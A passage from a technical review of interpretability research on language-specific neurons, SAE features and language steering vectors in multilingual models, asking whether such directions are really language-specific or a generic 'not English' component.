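| Unit | English | Spanish | French, Japanese, Swahili and Arabic | LAPE on English and Spanish | LAPE on all six languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
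| Spanish only | 1% | 60% | 1% each | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Generic non-English | 1% | 60% | 60% each | 0.08 | 1.63 |
| Universal | 60% | 60% | 60% each | 0.69 | 1.79 |

With only English and Spanish, the first two units are identical, and a researcher would call both of them Spanish units. With six languages, the Spanish unit still has a low score, while the generic unit's score rises close to the maximum of 1.79.

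Adding languages exposes the false Spanish unit but makes the generic unit hard to find, because its score is now close to that of a universal unit. With 61 languages, the two scores would differ by less than 0.02. A search for low-entropy units will skip both, so failing to find generic units this way is not evidence that they don't exist.

The choice of languages matters as well as their number. If we replaced French with Korean in the example, a unit that responds to all Romance languages would get the same score as the Spanish-only unit. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on which languages are included. They used English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese, so a neuron they assigned to Spanish might also respond to Portuguese or Italian.

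They fed the models 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language, kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, and assigned each to every language in which its firing rate passed a threshold. In LLaMA-2-70B this selected about 23,000 neurons. The counts for individual languages, from 836 for English to 6,154 for Spanish, add up to about 34,500, so the average "language-specific" neuron was assigned to 1.5 languages.

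Turning the neurons off also reveals this sharing. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the model's answers from 1 to 10 in each language. Deactivating the French neurons lowered the score for French answers from 4.19 to 2.50, and deactivating the Spanish neurons lowered the French score almost as far, to 2.57. Deactivating random neurons made no real difference, and deactivating the Spanish neurons lowered the Chinese and Japanese scores much less. The model therefore uses these neurons, but for French and Spanish the evidence supports neurons for a group of languages at least as well as it supports a separate set for each language.

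The cut-offs are also somewhat arbitrary. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applied LAPE to programming languages, warns that the results depend heavily on the thresholds.

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) adapted LAPE to SAE features, with much stricter criteria, in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*. A feature had to fire on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in one language, and its firing rate in every other language had to be less than half of that language's rate. Only 540 of about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B passed this test on 15 languages. Counting which language's features fired most often identified the language of new text about as well as fastText, a standard language identifier. This is good evidence that the features distinguish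 the 15 languages from one another. But the classifier had to choose one of the 15, so its accuracy doesn't show how the features respond to other languages, such as Catalan or Swahili.

### A measure based on strength

LAPE measures how often a unit fires but not how strongly. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) used strength instead in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. Their monolinguality measure, ν, is a feature's mean activation in one language minus the average of its mean activations in the others. They computed it for English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean, Thai, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, using 100 parallel sentences, in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

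With ten languages, ν strongly discounts a generic feature, meaning one that responds to every language except English. If such a feature has mean activation a in each non-English language and zero in English, its score for Spanish is a − 8a/9 = a/9. A feature that responds with the same strength to Spanish alone scores a. But ν is an absolute rather than a relative difference, so a generic feature more than nine times as strong would outrank the Spanish one. The generic feature would also appear with the same score on the list of every other non-English language, so comparing the lists would identify it.

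The measure gives a much smaller penalty to features that two languages share. A feature that responds equally to Spanish and French scores 8a/9 for each, only slightly less than one that responds to only one of them. This seems to have happened in Gemma 2 2B, where the second-ranked French feature is also among the top two for Spanish in six layers.

Other features look highly specific to one language. Feature 13788 in layer 10 of the same model has a high mean activation on Chinese and a very low one on the other nine languages, including Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese. For most languages, the top feature scored far above the rest. So at least some features in these models represent something closer to "Chinese" than to "not English".

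These features appear to respond partly to the language of the surrounding passage, not only to the current word. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o write short sentences ending in a noun, then replaced the noun with its equivalent in another language. After a Spanish beginning, French and Korean nouns activated the Spanish features more than they did alone, and activated their own languages' features less. The effect was larger for French nouns. The experiment used only five sentences per language.

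To test whether the model uses these features, Deng and colleagues applied directional ablation, which removes the part of each activation that lies along a feature's direction. They ablated the top two features of each language and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Predictions worsened much more in the target language than in the others. Ablating French features hardly affected Japanese but noticeably affected Spanish in some layers, which the researchers attribute to the shared feature. In some layers, ablating both French features together also worsened French predictions by more than the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone.

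Ablating a purely generic feature would have damaged Japanese and Korean along with French, so the ablations are better evidence for specific components than any probe accuracy. But they don't show what makes up a difference-of-means vector. Deng and colleagues chose the most language-specific features from dictionaries of many thousands, while the vector includes every feature whose average activation differs between the two sets of texts.

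They also used the features to decide where to apply a steering vector meant to make the model continue text in a different language. An ordinary difference-of-means vector changes every token, while their gated version changes a token only if the original language's features are active there. They checked the continuations with a language identifier. Across nine languages and three models, success rates ranged from 76% to 95% for the ordinary vector and from 72% to 97% for the gated one, which did better in 21 of 27 comparisons. They applied the gated vector to three layers but the ordinary one to a single layer, because the ordinary one did worse when applied to more. These results don't test English-contrast directions, since g cancels in vectors between two foreign languages, such as French and Japanese.

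### How Irish came to own most of the features

Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* shows that counting features by language can give a very wrong estimate of how much of a model is shared and how much is language-specific. The project trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on layer 28 of the 36 layers in Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter model built for more than 70 languages. It then recorded which features fired on about 1,000 parallel sentences in each of 61 languages.

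At first, a feature counted as language-specific if at least 60% of its firing was on text in one language. This gave 941 features, of which 752 (80%) counted as Irish. The criterion inflated the Irish count because an average Irish token activates about 645 features, compared with 143 for an English token and 90 for a Gujarati one. A feature that makes up the same small share of all activity in Irish and in Gujarati would fire about seven times as often per token in Irish. If these were the only two languages, about 88% of its firing would be on Irish, and it would count as an Irish feature.

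The correction gives every language the same total firing before comparing them. That left 226 language-specific features, about 1.4% of the dictionary. Irish still had 93 of them, and Irish and Welsh together had 52%. The other 59 languages had just over 100 between them, and 40 of the 61 languages had one feature or none.

The model may still represent each of those 40 languages separately, because a combination of features, each shared by a few languages, can identify one language, just as "Romance" and "spoken in Brazil" together pick out Portuguese. The counts come from one layer, and the project tested only the 60% cut-off. Cohere Labs warns against putting much weight on the counts for single languages, and nobody knows why Irish text activates so many features. The tokenizer doesn't explain the general pattern, since the languages whose text it splits most finely are among those with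 the fewest active features, but it could contribute to the high count for Irish.

About 76% of the features were "universal", meaning they fired broadly across scripts. This category would include a feature that fires in 60 languages but not in English, so the 76% figure doesn't show how much of the dictionary responds to non-English text in general but not to English. The classification also records only whether a feature fires, so it misses features that fire in every language but more strongly outside English. Those features would also contribute to an English-contrast direction.

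The project also checked whether the activity of language features tracks the quality of the model's answers. Tiny Aya often writes fluent Thai full of invented facts. Across 30 generated answers, the activity of its Thai features had almost no correlation with quality (0.05), though a sample this small could miss a moderate correlation. Their activity fell only in the one answer that switched out of Thai. This is how features for language identity should behave, and it means that strong activity in them doesn't show that the model is competent in the language.

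### Language or script

One of Tiny Aya's features fires on nearly all Thai text, and the project classifies it as a detector of Thai script. Few other languages use that script, so it is hard to tell from ordinary text whether a feature responds to the script or to the language. The two can be separated in Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, because a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss.

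*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) uses 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. For each pair of texts, it measures the overlap between the SAE features active at the final token in Gemma-3-27B. The measure is the *Jaccard index*, the number of features that both texts activate divided by the number that at least one activates. It is 1 for identical sets of features and 0 for sets that share none.

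| What changes between the two texts | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Script: Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 |
| Wording: an English sentence and its paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language: Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording: English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| The same, with an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

Changing the language altered the active features more than changing the script did, but the difference is only a few features. These dictionaries have about 10 to 20 active features at a time. If two texts each have 15, an overlap of 0.73 means they share 12 or 13, and an overlap of 0.50 means they share 10. Some of the difference may also come from wording, since a translation necessarily changes it and a paraphrase within English already lowers the overlap to 0.63.

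Looking only at the final token could hide the effect of script, because most such sentences end in a full stop, which is the same in both alphabets. Karne also averaged over all tokens and found the same ordering, although the results were less clearly separated from their baselines.

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) rewrote Hindi, Chinese and other languages in Latin letters and used LAPE to select the language-associated units for each version. In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between the units for the original and romanised versions was usually below 0.3, and the romanised versions shared almost no units with English. Shuffling the words in each sentence had much less effect. The units therefore seem to respond mainly to characters and word pieces, and less to grammar.

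The two results may be compatible. Karne points out that models rarely see romanised text, so romanising a text makes it unfamiliar as well as changing its script, while both forms of Serbian occur naturally. Another difference is that Karne counted all active features, many of which concern the topic of the sentence, while Verma and colleagues counted only units selected for responding to particular languages. Most features could stay active when the script changes, even if the few that mark the language do not. Running the LAPE selection on the two forms of Serbian would test this.

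A vector named after a language with its own script needs checking. If the units behind a Hindi-minus-English vector mostly respond to the Devanagari script, the vector may miss Hindi typed in Latin letters and respond to Marathi or Nepali, which also use Devanagari. The near-zero overlap between romanised text and English also suggests that Latin letters alone aren't enough for the model to represent a text as English.

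### When the label comes from a language model

Researchers can't inspect thousands of features by hand, so a language model usually writes a short label for each after reading the texts that activate it most. Karne mainly asked whether these labels hold in other languages. Karne selected features that had labels describing content and that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, then checked whether they fired on the same sentence in other forms.

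At layer 53, near the end of the network, the features missed 7.3% of English paraphrases, 15.4% of the original Russian sentences, 25.6% of sentences in Latin-script Serbian and 34.6% in Cyrillic Serbian. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic. Choosing features that respond to English and Russian favours those two languages, but doesn't favour one Serbian alphabet over the other. Karne suggests that the features miss Cyrillic Serbian most often because it is the rarest of the four in web text.

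A feature with a content label can fail to activate on text that fits the label. A feature labelled "Spanish" could have the reverse problem and activate on languages that the label doesn't mention. Readers can't detect either problem from the label, because it describes only the texts that activated the feature most. The label can even be wrong about those texts. For example, Cohere Labs found a feature labelled for Japanese politeness whose strongest activation was on a Tamil token.

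### Looking for a "not English" unit

Few of these studies would detect a generic non-English unit, because they were designed to find units that respond to one language. Andrylie and colleagues also counted shared features, but they put all those shared by 9 to 15 languages in one group. That group would include both universal features and any feature that responds to every language except English.

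An older method makes generic units easier to find. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, ranked neurons by how well their activation separates one language from five others. They kept the top 1,000 and the bottom 1,000, which are consistently less active in the target language than in the others. When the target is English, we would expect a neuron that responds to all the other languages to rank near the bottom.

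Kojima and colleagues then fixed these bottom-ranked neurons at their typical values for English text and let the models write without a prompt. In XGLM-564M, a small multilingual model, this raised the share of English texts from 40% to 77%, compared with 62% for the top-ranked neurons. English was the only one of the six languages for which the bottom-ranked neurons worked better, as we might expect if suppressing a "foreign" signal helps produce English. But in BLOOM-1.7B, the top-ranked neurons worked better for English, and the bottom-ranked ones for Spanish and Chinese. They weren't looking for generic "not English" neurons, and a neuron can rank low for English without responding equally to the other five languages.

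In XGLM-564M, they also found that the neurons selected for any two languages overlapped by less than 5%. Generic "not English" neurons could still exist. In a test with equal amounts of text in six languages, a perfect "not English" neuron would score about 0.20 as a detector of Spanish, where chance is 0.17 and a perfect detector scores 1. That score would put it in the middle of the Spanish ranking, so it would not be selected for the overlap comparison.

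Automatic labels suggest a few candidates. In Neuronpedia, the public directory from which Karne took labels, one feature in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B has the label "foreign language phrases and structural elements". A feature in GPT-2 small has two Neuronpedia labels from different models, one describing words in a foreign language and the other describing non-Latin characters, so it is unclear whether the feature responds to language or script. Nobody seems to have tested either feature on a balanced set of languages.

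Such a feature could also be a product of the dictionary. The dictionaries that Andrylie and colleagues used for Gemma 2 were trained mainly on English text. A dictionary trained on little Swahili or Thai might use one feature for both, even if the model itself represents them separately.

The opposite error, missing a generic "not English" component that does exist, is also possible. A sparse autoencoder never reproduces an activation perfectly, and *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that work on features can't detect or change anything in the part the autoencoder misses. A generic component could lie partly there, or consist of small differences across hundreds of features. It would then contribute to every English-contrast direction, even though researchers couldn't label any single feature "not English".

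## Steering experiments: which language comes out

The most direct way to check whether a language direction is labelled correctly is to add it to a model's activations and see which language the model writes. If a vector labelled "Dutch" is mostly a "not English" vector, the model should often write in a foreign language other than Dutch. Most published studies count only how often the intended language appeared. In several models, those counts are enough to rule out that all the language directions are a single "not English" direction. But they give little information about what the model wrote when it missed the intended language, and those outputs are where a shared "not English" component would show.

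### The steering step and the score

Researchers usually steer by adding a vector to the residual stream at one layer:

h′ = h + α v/‖v‖

As before, h is the residual stream, v is the language direction and α sets the strength. Dividing v by its length ‖v‖ ensures that the same α always adds a vector of the same size. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) repeated this addition at the last position each time the model generated a token, so the steering lasted for the whole answer.

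For an SAE feature, v is the feature's direction in the residual stream, d_j. Chou and colleagues raised feature j by Δ_j, its average activation on text in the target language minus its average on English text. The part of an SAE that converts features back into activations is linear, so this amounts to adding Δ_j d_j to h. Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, also added a multiple of d_j, but they chose the multiple by comparing with several languages instead of English alone.

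All three groups scored the output with fastText, which can identify more than 170 languages. Chou and colleagues counted a hit when fastText classified the text as the target language. The other two groups also required a confidence of at least 0.5, so an answer that is half Dutch and half English can count as a miss.

FastText also predicts a language for each miss, but the published scores discard that prediction. The quality scores don't show which language came out either, because Chou and colleagues gave every miss a meaning score of zero, and Wong and colleagues measured translation quality only on the hits. A *target-by-output table*, with one row per steering vector and one column per language produced, would keep this information.

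### What a success rate can rule out

A high success rate for Spanish alone is weak evidence that a vector is specific to Spanish, but high success rates across many languages are much stronger evidence that the vectors are language-specific. If vectors built for twelve languages were all the same generic direction, they would produce the same outputs on the same prompts, so every row of the target-by-output table would be identical. The twelve success rates, one from each row, would then match the twelve entries of a single row. Each output counts as at most one language, so those entries can't add up to more than 100%, and the average success rate can't exceed 1/12, or 8.3%.

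Wong and colleagues tested English-contrast difference-of-means vectors for twelve languages as a baseline for their own method. Averaged over three datasets, the vectors produced the intended language 54% of the time in Gemma 3 1B, 85% in Gemma 3 4B and 74% in Llama 3.1 8B. Within each model and dataset, they applied all twelve vectors to the same layer at the same strength, so differences in settings can't explain why different vectors produced different languages. The vectors therefore contain a good deal of information about individual languages.

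The same reasoning applies to the SAE features. Chou and colleagues' best features averaged 91% over four languages, where a single generic direction could reach at most 25%. Zwirner and colleagues' best features averaged about 92% over five languages and three models, where the limit for a generic direction is 20%. Both groups looked at the results to pick the best feature and layer for each language, which makes the limit less strict, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

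Zwirner and colleagues also reran the neuron method of Kojima and colleagues, with different results. In Gemma 2 2B, success rates ranged from 0% to 14% and averaged 5%. This is below the 20% limit, so a generic direction or a vector with no effect could do as well. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 45%, with 80% for German and 1% for Chinese.

The limit rules out only complete collapse. A vector could be mostly generic and still contain enough of its own language to determine the output language. A few vectors could also collapse without changing the average much if most of them work.

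### What the model writes without steering

To recognise collapse, we need to know which foreign language a model defaults to when none is specified. Wong and colleagues measured this with a prompt that began "Translate an English sentence into a target language", gave the sentence, and ended with "Target language:", without naming a language.

On 100 sentences from FLORES+, a parallel translation dataset, the unsteered Gemma 3 4B wrote Spanish 44 times, French 13 times, Italian three times, German and Chinese twice each, and Indonesian once. It never wrote Portuguese, Vietnamese, Polish, Czech, Turkish or Dutch. The remaining 35 outputs could be English, a language outside these twelve, or text that fastText couldn't classify with confidence. Llama 3.1 8B wrote Spanish nine times and French three times. Gemma 3 1B wrote none of the twelve languages on FLORES+, but it wrote German 20 times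 in 100 on the Tatoeba dataset's short sentences.

One baseline shows how such a preference can be mistaken for successful steering. Wong and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the activations for each target language with no comparison text, so the resulting axes are unlikely to represent the language itself. Yet in Gemma 3 4B, the "Spanish" vector produced Spanish for 54% of FLORES+ sentences, and the "French" vector produced French for 39%. The rate was 4% to 6% for the German, Italian and Chinese vectors, 1% for the Indonesian vector, and zero for the other six.

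The success rates for all twelve languages add up to 110%, hardly more than the 100% that could be achieved by using the same vector for every language. Testing only Spanish and French might have made the method look moderately effective. The rise in French from 13% to 39% suggests that the vectors had some effect, but perhaps they only disturbed the model enough to make it switch out of English more often.

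The wording of the prompt also affects what an experiment tests. A request to translate into an unnamed language already moves the model away from English, so the vector mainly has to determine which foreign language the model writes. With an ordinary English prompt, the vector has to both move the model away from English and determine which language replaces it.

### Vectors defined against English

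Chou and colleagues used 500 ordinary English prompts, such as "A just society should provide". In Gemma-2-9B, changing one feature produced Chinese 97.8% of the time, Japanese 93.8%, Spanish 88.8% and French 85.2%. If these were generic "not English" features and the model fell back on a well-represented European language, Spanish or French should have had the highest rates.

These results are somewhat surprising, because when English is the only comparison, a feature that responds to every foreign language can rank as high as one that responds only to Spanish. But Chou and colleagues tried the three highest-ranked features at each layer and reported the best, and that selection would probably rule out a generic feature. The experiment therefore shows that language-specific features are among the top three, but not that the comparison with English is enough to identify them.

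They also tested the features without relying on the model's output. They ran text in each language through the model and measured how much each attention head (a component that moves information between token positions) contributed to each language's feature. At layer 29, one head dominated when the text matched the feature's language, but not when it didn't. This held across all four languages, including French with Spanish and Chinese with Japanese. A generic "not English" feature should receive similar contributions from text in any non-English language, so these features seem to be more specific than the ranking method guaranteed.

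Difference-of-means vectors have no such selection step. In Gemma 3 4B, their success did not depend only on how often the unsteered model wrote each language. The model almost never wrote Vietnamese, Indonesian or Turkish unprompted, but on FLORES+ the vectors for these languages succeeded 96%, 89% and 83% of the time, respectively. The Chinese vector succeeded only 42% of the time, although Chinese was among the few foreign languages that the unsteered model did write.

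The results for Gemma 3 1B are more worrying. On the same sentences, its Spanish vector succeeded 82% of the time and its Vietnamese vector 80%, but its Turkish vector succeeded only 21% of the time, Dutch 11%, Czech 1% and Polish 0%. When the prompt named the language, the model produced Turkish 76% of the time, Dutch 90%, Czech 80% and Polish 83%. Lack of ability therefore can't explain most of the failures, although writing a language on request may be easier than writing it in response to changed activations.

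The direct comparison of methods gives little evidence that more elaborate vectors avoid these problems. Linear discriminant analysis, which, like a probe, looks for the direction that best separates a target language from the others, reached 9%, 43% and 62% in the three models, less than difference of means in each. According to Wong and colleagues, the 32-language benchmark *CLaS-Bench* also found that difference of means consistently beat more complex methods.

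### Vectors defined against several languages

Zwirner and colleagues followed the method of Chou and colleagues but ranked features differently, using each feature's activation on the target language minus its average activation on the other five languages in their data. The six languages were English, Spanish, French, German, Chinese and Japanese.

The score penalises generic features. It has the same form as the monolinguality measure of Deng and colleagues, and with six languages a generic feature scores a fifth as much as an equally active Spanish-only one. The paper also claims that the score filters out features that respond across a language family, but this is less convincing with these six languages. A feature shared by Spanish and French scores four-fifths as much as a Spanish-only one and could easily rank near the top for both languages.

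Both groups tested Gemma 2 9B with SAEs of the same size from the same public collection, which makes a rough comparison possible:

| Target language | Features ranked against English (Chou and colleagues) | Features ranked against five languages (Zwirner and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 97.8% | 92% |
| Japanese | 93.8% | 99% |
| Spanish | 88.8% | 80% |
| French | 85.2% | 86% |

The table shows no sign that the broader comparison changed which languages came out. But we can't isolate the effect of the ranking from it, because nearly everything else differed too. Zwirner and colleagues used 100 translation prompts, which already call for a foreign language, while Chou and colleagues used 500 open-ended English ones. Zwirner and colleagues also summarised each sentence by a feature's median activation over its tokens. The median is zero unless the feature is active on about half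 the tokens, so this favours features that stay active throughout a sentence. Chou and colleagues used only the last token for their main results.

A fair test would rank the features both ways in the same model and run both selections on the same prompts, but Zwirner and colleagues didn't repeat the English-only ranking. The two rankings may well have chosen some of the same features, in which case similar success rates would not be surprising.

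One experiment suits this question particularly well because the prompt contained no words in any language. The model was given only the marker that begins a text and generated 100 texts for each feature. If a feature only meant "not English", the model should produce whichever foreign language it is most likely to generate. Features from late layers produced the intended language up to 88% of the time, while those from early layers mostly failed. In those failures, the model might have kept writing English or switched to another foreign language, but the results show only the share of texts in the intended language.

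### Random tokens as the comparison

Wong and colleagues avoided comparison languages altogether. They wanted a method for situations where a researcher has text in the target language and nothing else, and used random tokens to find the features that have nothing to do with language. Their method works as follows:

1. Take about 100 sentences in the target language. For each one, create a random sequence of about the same length by drawing tokens uniformly from the model's vocabulary.
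2. Find the features that are active somewhere in at least a fraction τ of the sentences, where τ is between 0.8 and 1.
3. Find the features that are active somewhere in at least the same fraction of the random sequences, and remove them from the first set.
4. Add up the directions of the strongest remaining features, weighted by their average activation on the target language, to make a steering vector.

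In Llama 3.1 8B, almost all the features that were consistently active on a language were also consistently active on random tokens. Removing these usually left fewer than five features per language. Without this step, accuracy fell by a factor of about 18, because features that respond to things like punctuation and spacing dominated the steering vector.

This filter could remove a generic "not English" feature or miss it, depending on what triggers the feature. A multilingual model's vocabulary contains pieces of many languages, so a random sequence contains many foreign fragments. Suppose a feature fires on 10% of random tokens. The chance that it fires at least once in a sequence of 40 independent tokens is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 98.5%, so the filter removes it. At 4%, the chance is about 80%, right at the lowest threshold used. But the filter would miss a feature that needs a run of coherent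 foreign text, because random tokens would not trigger it. This is a realistic possibility, since Deng and colleagues found that language features respond partly to the surrounding passage.

The selectivity tests suggest that few generic "not English" features remained, at least among the strongest. Wong and colleagues measured the strongest remaining feature for English, Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese in Llama 3.1 8B. Each non-English feature was strongly active on its own language and almost inactive on the other four, whereas a generic feature would have responded to all four foreign languages. They then used directional ablation to remove the top two features of each language. Removing a foreign language's features made the model substantially worse at predicting text in that language but hardly affected the others. Removing the English features had almost no effect on any language.

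These tests are good evidence against the not-English reading, but they don't exclude the group reading. The five languages include Portuguese without Spanish or Italian, German without Dutch, and Polish without Czech, so a feature for all Western Romance languages, for example, would look like a Portuguese feature. The steering experiments included these relatives, so the missing comparisons would have been easy to add.

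Wong and colleagues also replaced the random tokens with other text, which comes closest to a controlled test of the contrast set. In one version, the filter used text from the other eleven target languages. This should remove any feature that responds to foreign text in general. In another, the filter used English text, which would leave such a feature in place. The average accuracies on FLORES+ were:

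| Model | Random tokens | Eleven other languages | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.8% | 80.0% | 81.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 68.8% | 72.1% | 54.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 60.4% | 63.3% | 63.7% |

In two of the models, the choice between English and other languages made no real difference. Either few generic features passed the English filter, or those that did were too weak to affect the output. In Gemma 3 4B, accuracy was 17.5 points lower with English. The paper's explanation is that English text may also remove features that closely related languages need. Generic features left in the vector could also explain the drop, and this is the model that wrote Spanish 44% of the time without steering.

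If the English filter removed useful features, the losses should be concentrated in close relatives of English, such as Dutch and German. If it left generic features in, the losses should be more widespread, and Spanish should appear among the misses. The published figures can't distinguish these explanations because they are averages over twelve languages. The experiment also kept the layer and strength that suited random tokens, which could have put the other filters at a disadvantage.

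The filtered vectors allow a second look at the failures in Gemma 3 1B. Here are the success rates on FLORES+ for seven of the twelve languages. Both kinds of vector had the same length and went into the same layer at the same strength:

| Target language | English-contrast vector | Vector from filtered features |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 82% | 90% |
| German | 69% | 84% |
| Vietnamese | 80% | 52% |
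| Turkish | 21% | 40% |
| Dutch | 11% | 69% |
| Czech | 1% | 34% |
| Polish | 0% | 43% |

Steering can therefore make this model write Dutch, Polish and Czech, but steering with the English-contrast vectors mostly doesn't. The difference seems to depend on which features stay in the vector, not on the use of a sparse dictionary. Wong and colleagues also computed the English difference in the same dictionary using all of its features, and these vectors reached only 6% for Dutch, 1% for Czech and 0% for Polish.

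The toy model predicts roughly this result for fixed-length vectors with a large generic component and a small specific one. The result is the most suggestive evidence for collapse in these experiments, but there are at least two reasons for caution.

Wong and colleagues chose the layer and strength using only Chinese, Spanish, French and German, so stronger steering might have been enough for Dutch. The pattern also does not hold in the larger models. In Gemma 3 4B, the filtered vectors failed on Polish and Czech, at 5% and 2%, while the English-contrast vectors reached 83% and 69%. In Llama, the filtered Dutch vector reached 24% and the English-contrast vector reached 95%.

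If a generic component were mainly harmful, removing it should make the intended language appear more often. Across all three datasets, the filtered vectors produced the intended language more often than difference of means in Gemma 3 1B (62% against 54%), but less often in Gemma 3 4B (72% against 85%) and Llama. One possible reason is that a shared push away from English helps as long as the vector also contains enough information about the target language. When the filtered vectors did produce the intended language in the two larger models, the translations were better.

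Llama's published average accuracy is too high because it leaves out scores of zero. The filtered Chinese vector reached 90% on FLORES+, 73% on WikiMatrix and 0% on Tatoeba, but its published average of 81.5% covers only the first two. The averages for Czech, Turkish and Dutch omit zeros too. Counting the zeros lowers the model's average accuracy from 67.7% to 61.3% and the paper's combined score for accuracy and translation quality from 23.4 to 21.7. Difference of means scored 22.2, so the claim that the new method was best on all three models doesn't hold for Llama.

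In at least one of the failures, the vector probably had almost no effect, rather than pushing the model towards the wrong language. On Tatoeba, Llama wrote Vietnamese for 2% of sentences with the filtered vector, the same share as without steering, and the translation-quality score of those few outputs was also identical.

### Dictionaries trained on English or on 21 languages

If an SAE trained mostly on English merges several foreign languages into one feature, steering with that feature would look like collapse, even though the SAE caused the merging. *Multilingual Steering by Design* tests how much the training text matters. For both Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers trained one set of SAEs on English Wikipedia and another on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in 21 languages, with the same design and settings. They trained each SAE on about 123 million tokens, or roughly 6 million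 per language in the multilingual set.

The vectors contrast each language with all the others, so only a small part of any generic component remains. The prompts are also a stricter test of a generic vector than those in the other studies. Each prompt contains an English sentence to translate and an instruction in one foreign language, while the steering vector is for another. If the instruction is in German and the vector is for Turkish, a vector that only meant "not English" would not push the model away from German. The experiment covers all 380 combinations of 20 instruction languages with 19 steering languages, and includes Maltese and Tibetan, which are much less common on the web than the languages in the other three studies.

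In Gemma-2-9B, the multilingual SAEs did better than the English-only ones at producing the intended language and preserving meaning, in both translation and summarisation. In Llama, the gains in quality were smaller, and the paper describes output-language accuracy only as competitive. So the text an SAE is trained on can affect steering, at least in one model. The headline results are average differences from publicly available SAEs, so they can't show whether the English-only vectors failed by leaving the model in the instruction's language, returning it to English, or producing a third language.

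The paper connects steering failure with a shared direction. It defines *separability* as the proportion of variation among the language vectors that lies off their main shared axis. At zero, the vectors lie along one line and differ only in length and sign, so steering with them couldn't select among 21 languages. Steering consistently failed as separability approached zero. Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, had lower separability than the model's own residual stream at every layer, and steering with it achieved almost nothing.

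Zwirner and colleagues also used Llama Scope, but they produced the intended language 74% to 99% of the time. They added a single selected feature, whereas the vectors in *Multilingual Steering by Design* combined differences across the whole dictionary. Wong and colleagues found the same contrast within one study. Their English-difference vectors built from all of Llama Scope's features averaged 11%, while their vectors from a few filtered features did far better. Llama Scope therefore contains features for individual languages, but including other differences in the vector can overwhelm their effect.

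Another measurement by Wong and colleagues suggests what some of those differences might be. In Llama, the features that their method didn't assign to any language were active in all five languages tested, but noticeably more active on English. Subtracting the English average would then add the same "less English" contribution to every language's vector, which would act as a generic component, as in the toy model. This can't be the whole explanation for the failures, because ordinary difference-of-means vectors also subtract English and reached 74% in the same model.

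### Where the misses went

For most of these experiments, sample outputs are the only direct evidence of what the models wrote besides the target language. Chou and colleagues published 20 steered continuations for five prompts in four languages. All of them reach the intended language, but five begin with some English. One Spanish example continues with "allowing students to access educational material" before switching to Spanish mid-sentence. A Japanese example opens with a phrase in what looks like Chinese word order, the only hint of a third language. These outputs came from the best feature for each language, so they are the least likely to show collapse.

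Zwirner and colleagues published five translations by steered Llama, one per language. Each begins as a recognisable translation and then goes wrong, but none switches to a foreign language other than its target. The German one continues in English, and the Chinese one repeats the English source with Chinese phrases mixed in. The French and Spanish ones end in long strings of repeated digits. The Japanese one moves on to an unrelated passage about the Beijing Olympics, still in Japanese.

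Question answering produced more misses. Zwirner and colleagues gave Llama a passage and a question in English and wanted the answer in another language:

| Answer language | Steering only | Instruction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 38% | 36% | 84% |
| Spanish | 80% | 29% | 95% |
| Chinese | 82% | 20% | 96% |

Wong and colleagues ran a similar experiment and inspected the answers given in response to an instruction alone. Almost all were in English, which clearly shows what language came out instead of the requested one, but under prompting rather than steering. Zwirner and colleagues don't report the language of the 62% of steered answers that weren't in German.

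The strong results for the combination could also occur with a partly generic vector. The instruction could specify the language, while the vector added the push away from English that the instruction lacked. For Spanish and Chinese, steering alone worked too well for the vector to be purely generic, but the German vector may still be. A useful control would be to combine a German instruction with the Chinese vector. If this produced German much more often than the instruction alone, the likely reason would be a push away from English that the two vectors share.

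Steering strength also affects the type of failure. Zwirner and colleagues found that halving it made the intended language much less common. Wong and colleagues found that steering too strongly with their filtered features ruined the translations while language accuracy stayed relatively high, and concluded that the model was producing incoherent tokens in the target language. One would not expect a generic "not English" direction to keep the output mostly in the right language.

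The English-contrast vectors in Gemma 3 1B would be good candidates for a collapse check. On FLORES+, 89 of the 100 outputs for Dutch, 99 for Czech and all 100 for Polish missed the target language, and rerunning fastText on them would take little compute. If most were in English, the vectors were probably too weak. If only the Dutch vector produced German, the result would be hard to interpret, because the two languages are closely related and German was also the model's most common unprompted choice on Tatoeba. But if the Polish and Czech vectors also produced German or Spanish, a generic "not English" direction would explain the results much better than similarity between languages.

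## Which language a model falls back on

The second half of the collapse claim is that a model steered away from English without a clear target writes in the foreign language it saw most in training. Simple arithmetic shows how a model could end up writing in a well-represented language even if the vector doesn't favor it. But training share can affect the outcome only through each language's odds before steering, which also depend on other factors.

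### Why a generic push favours Spanish

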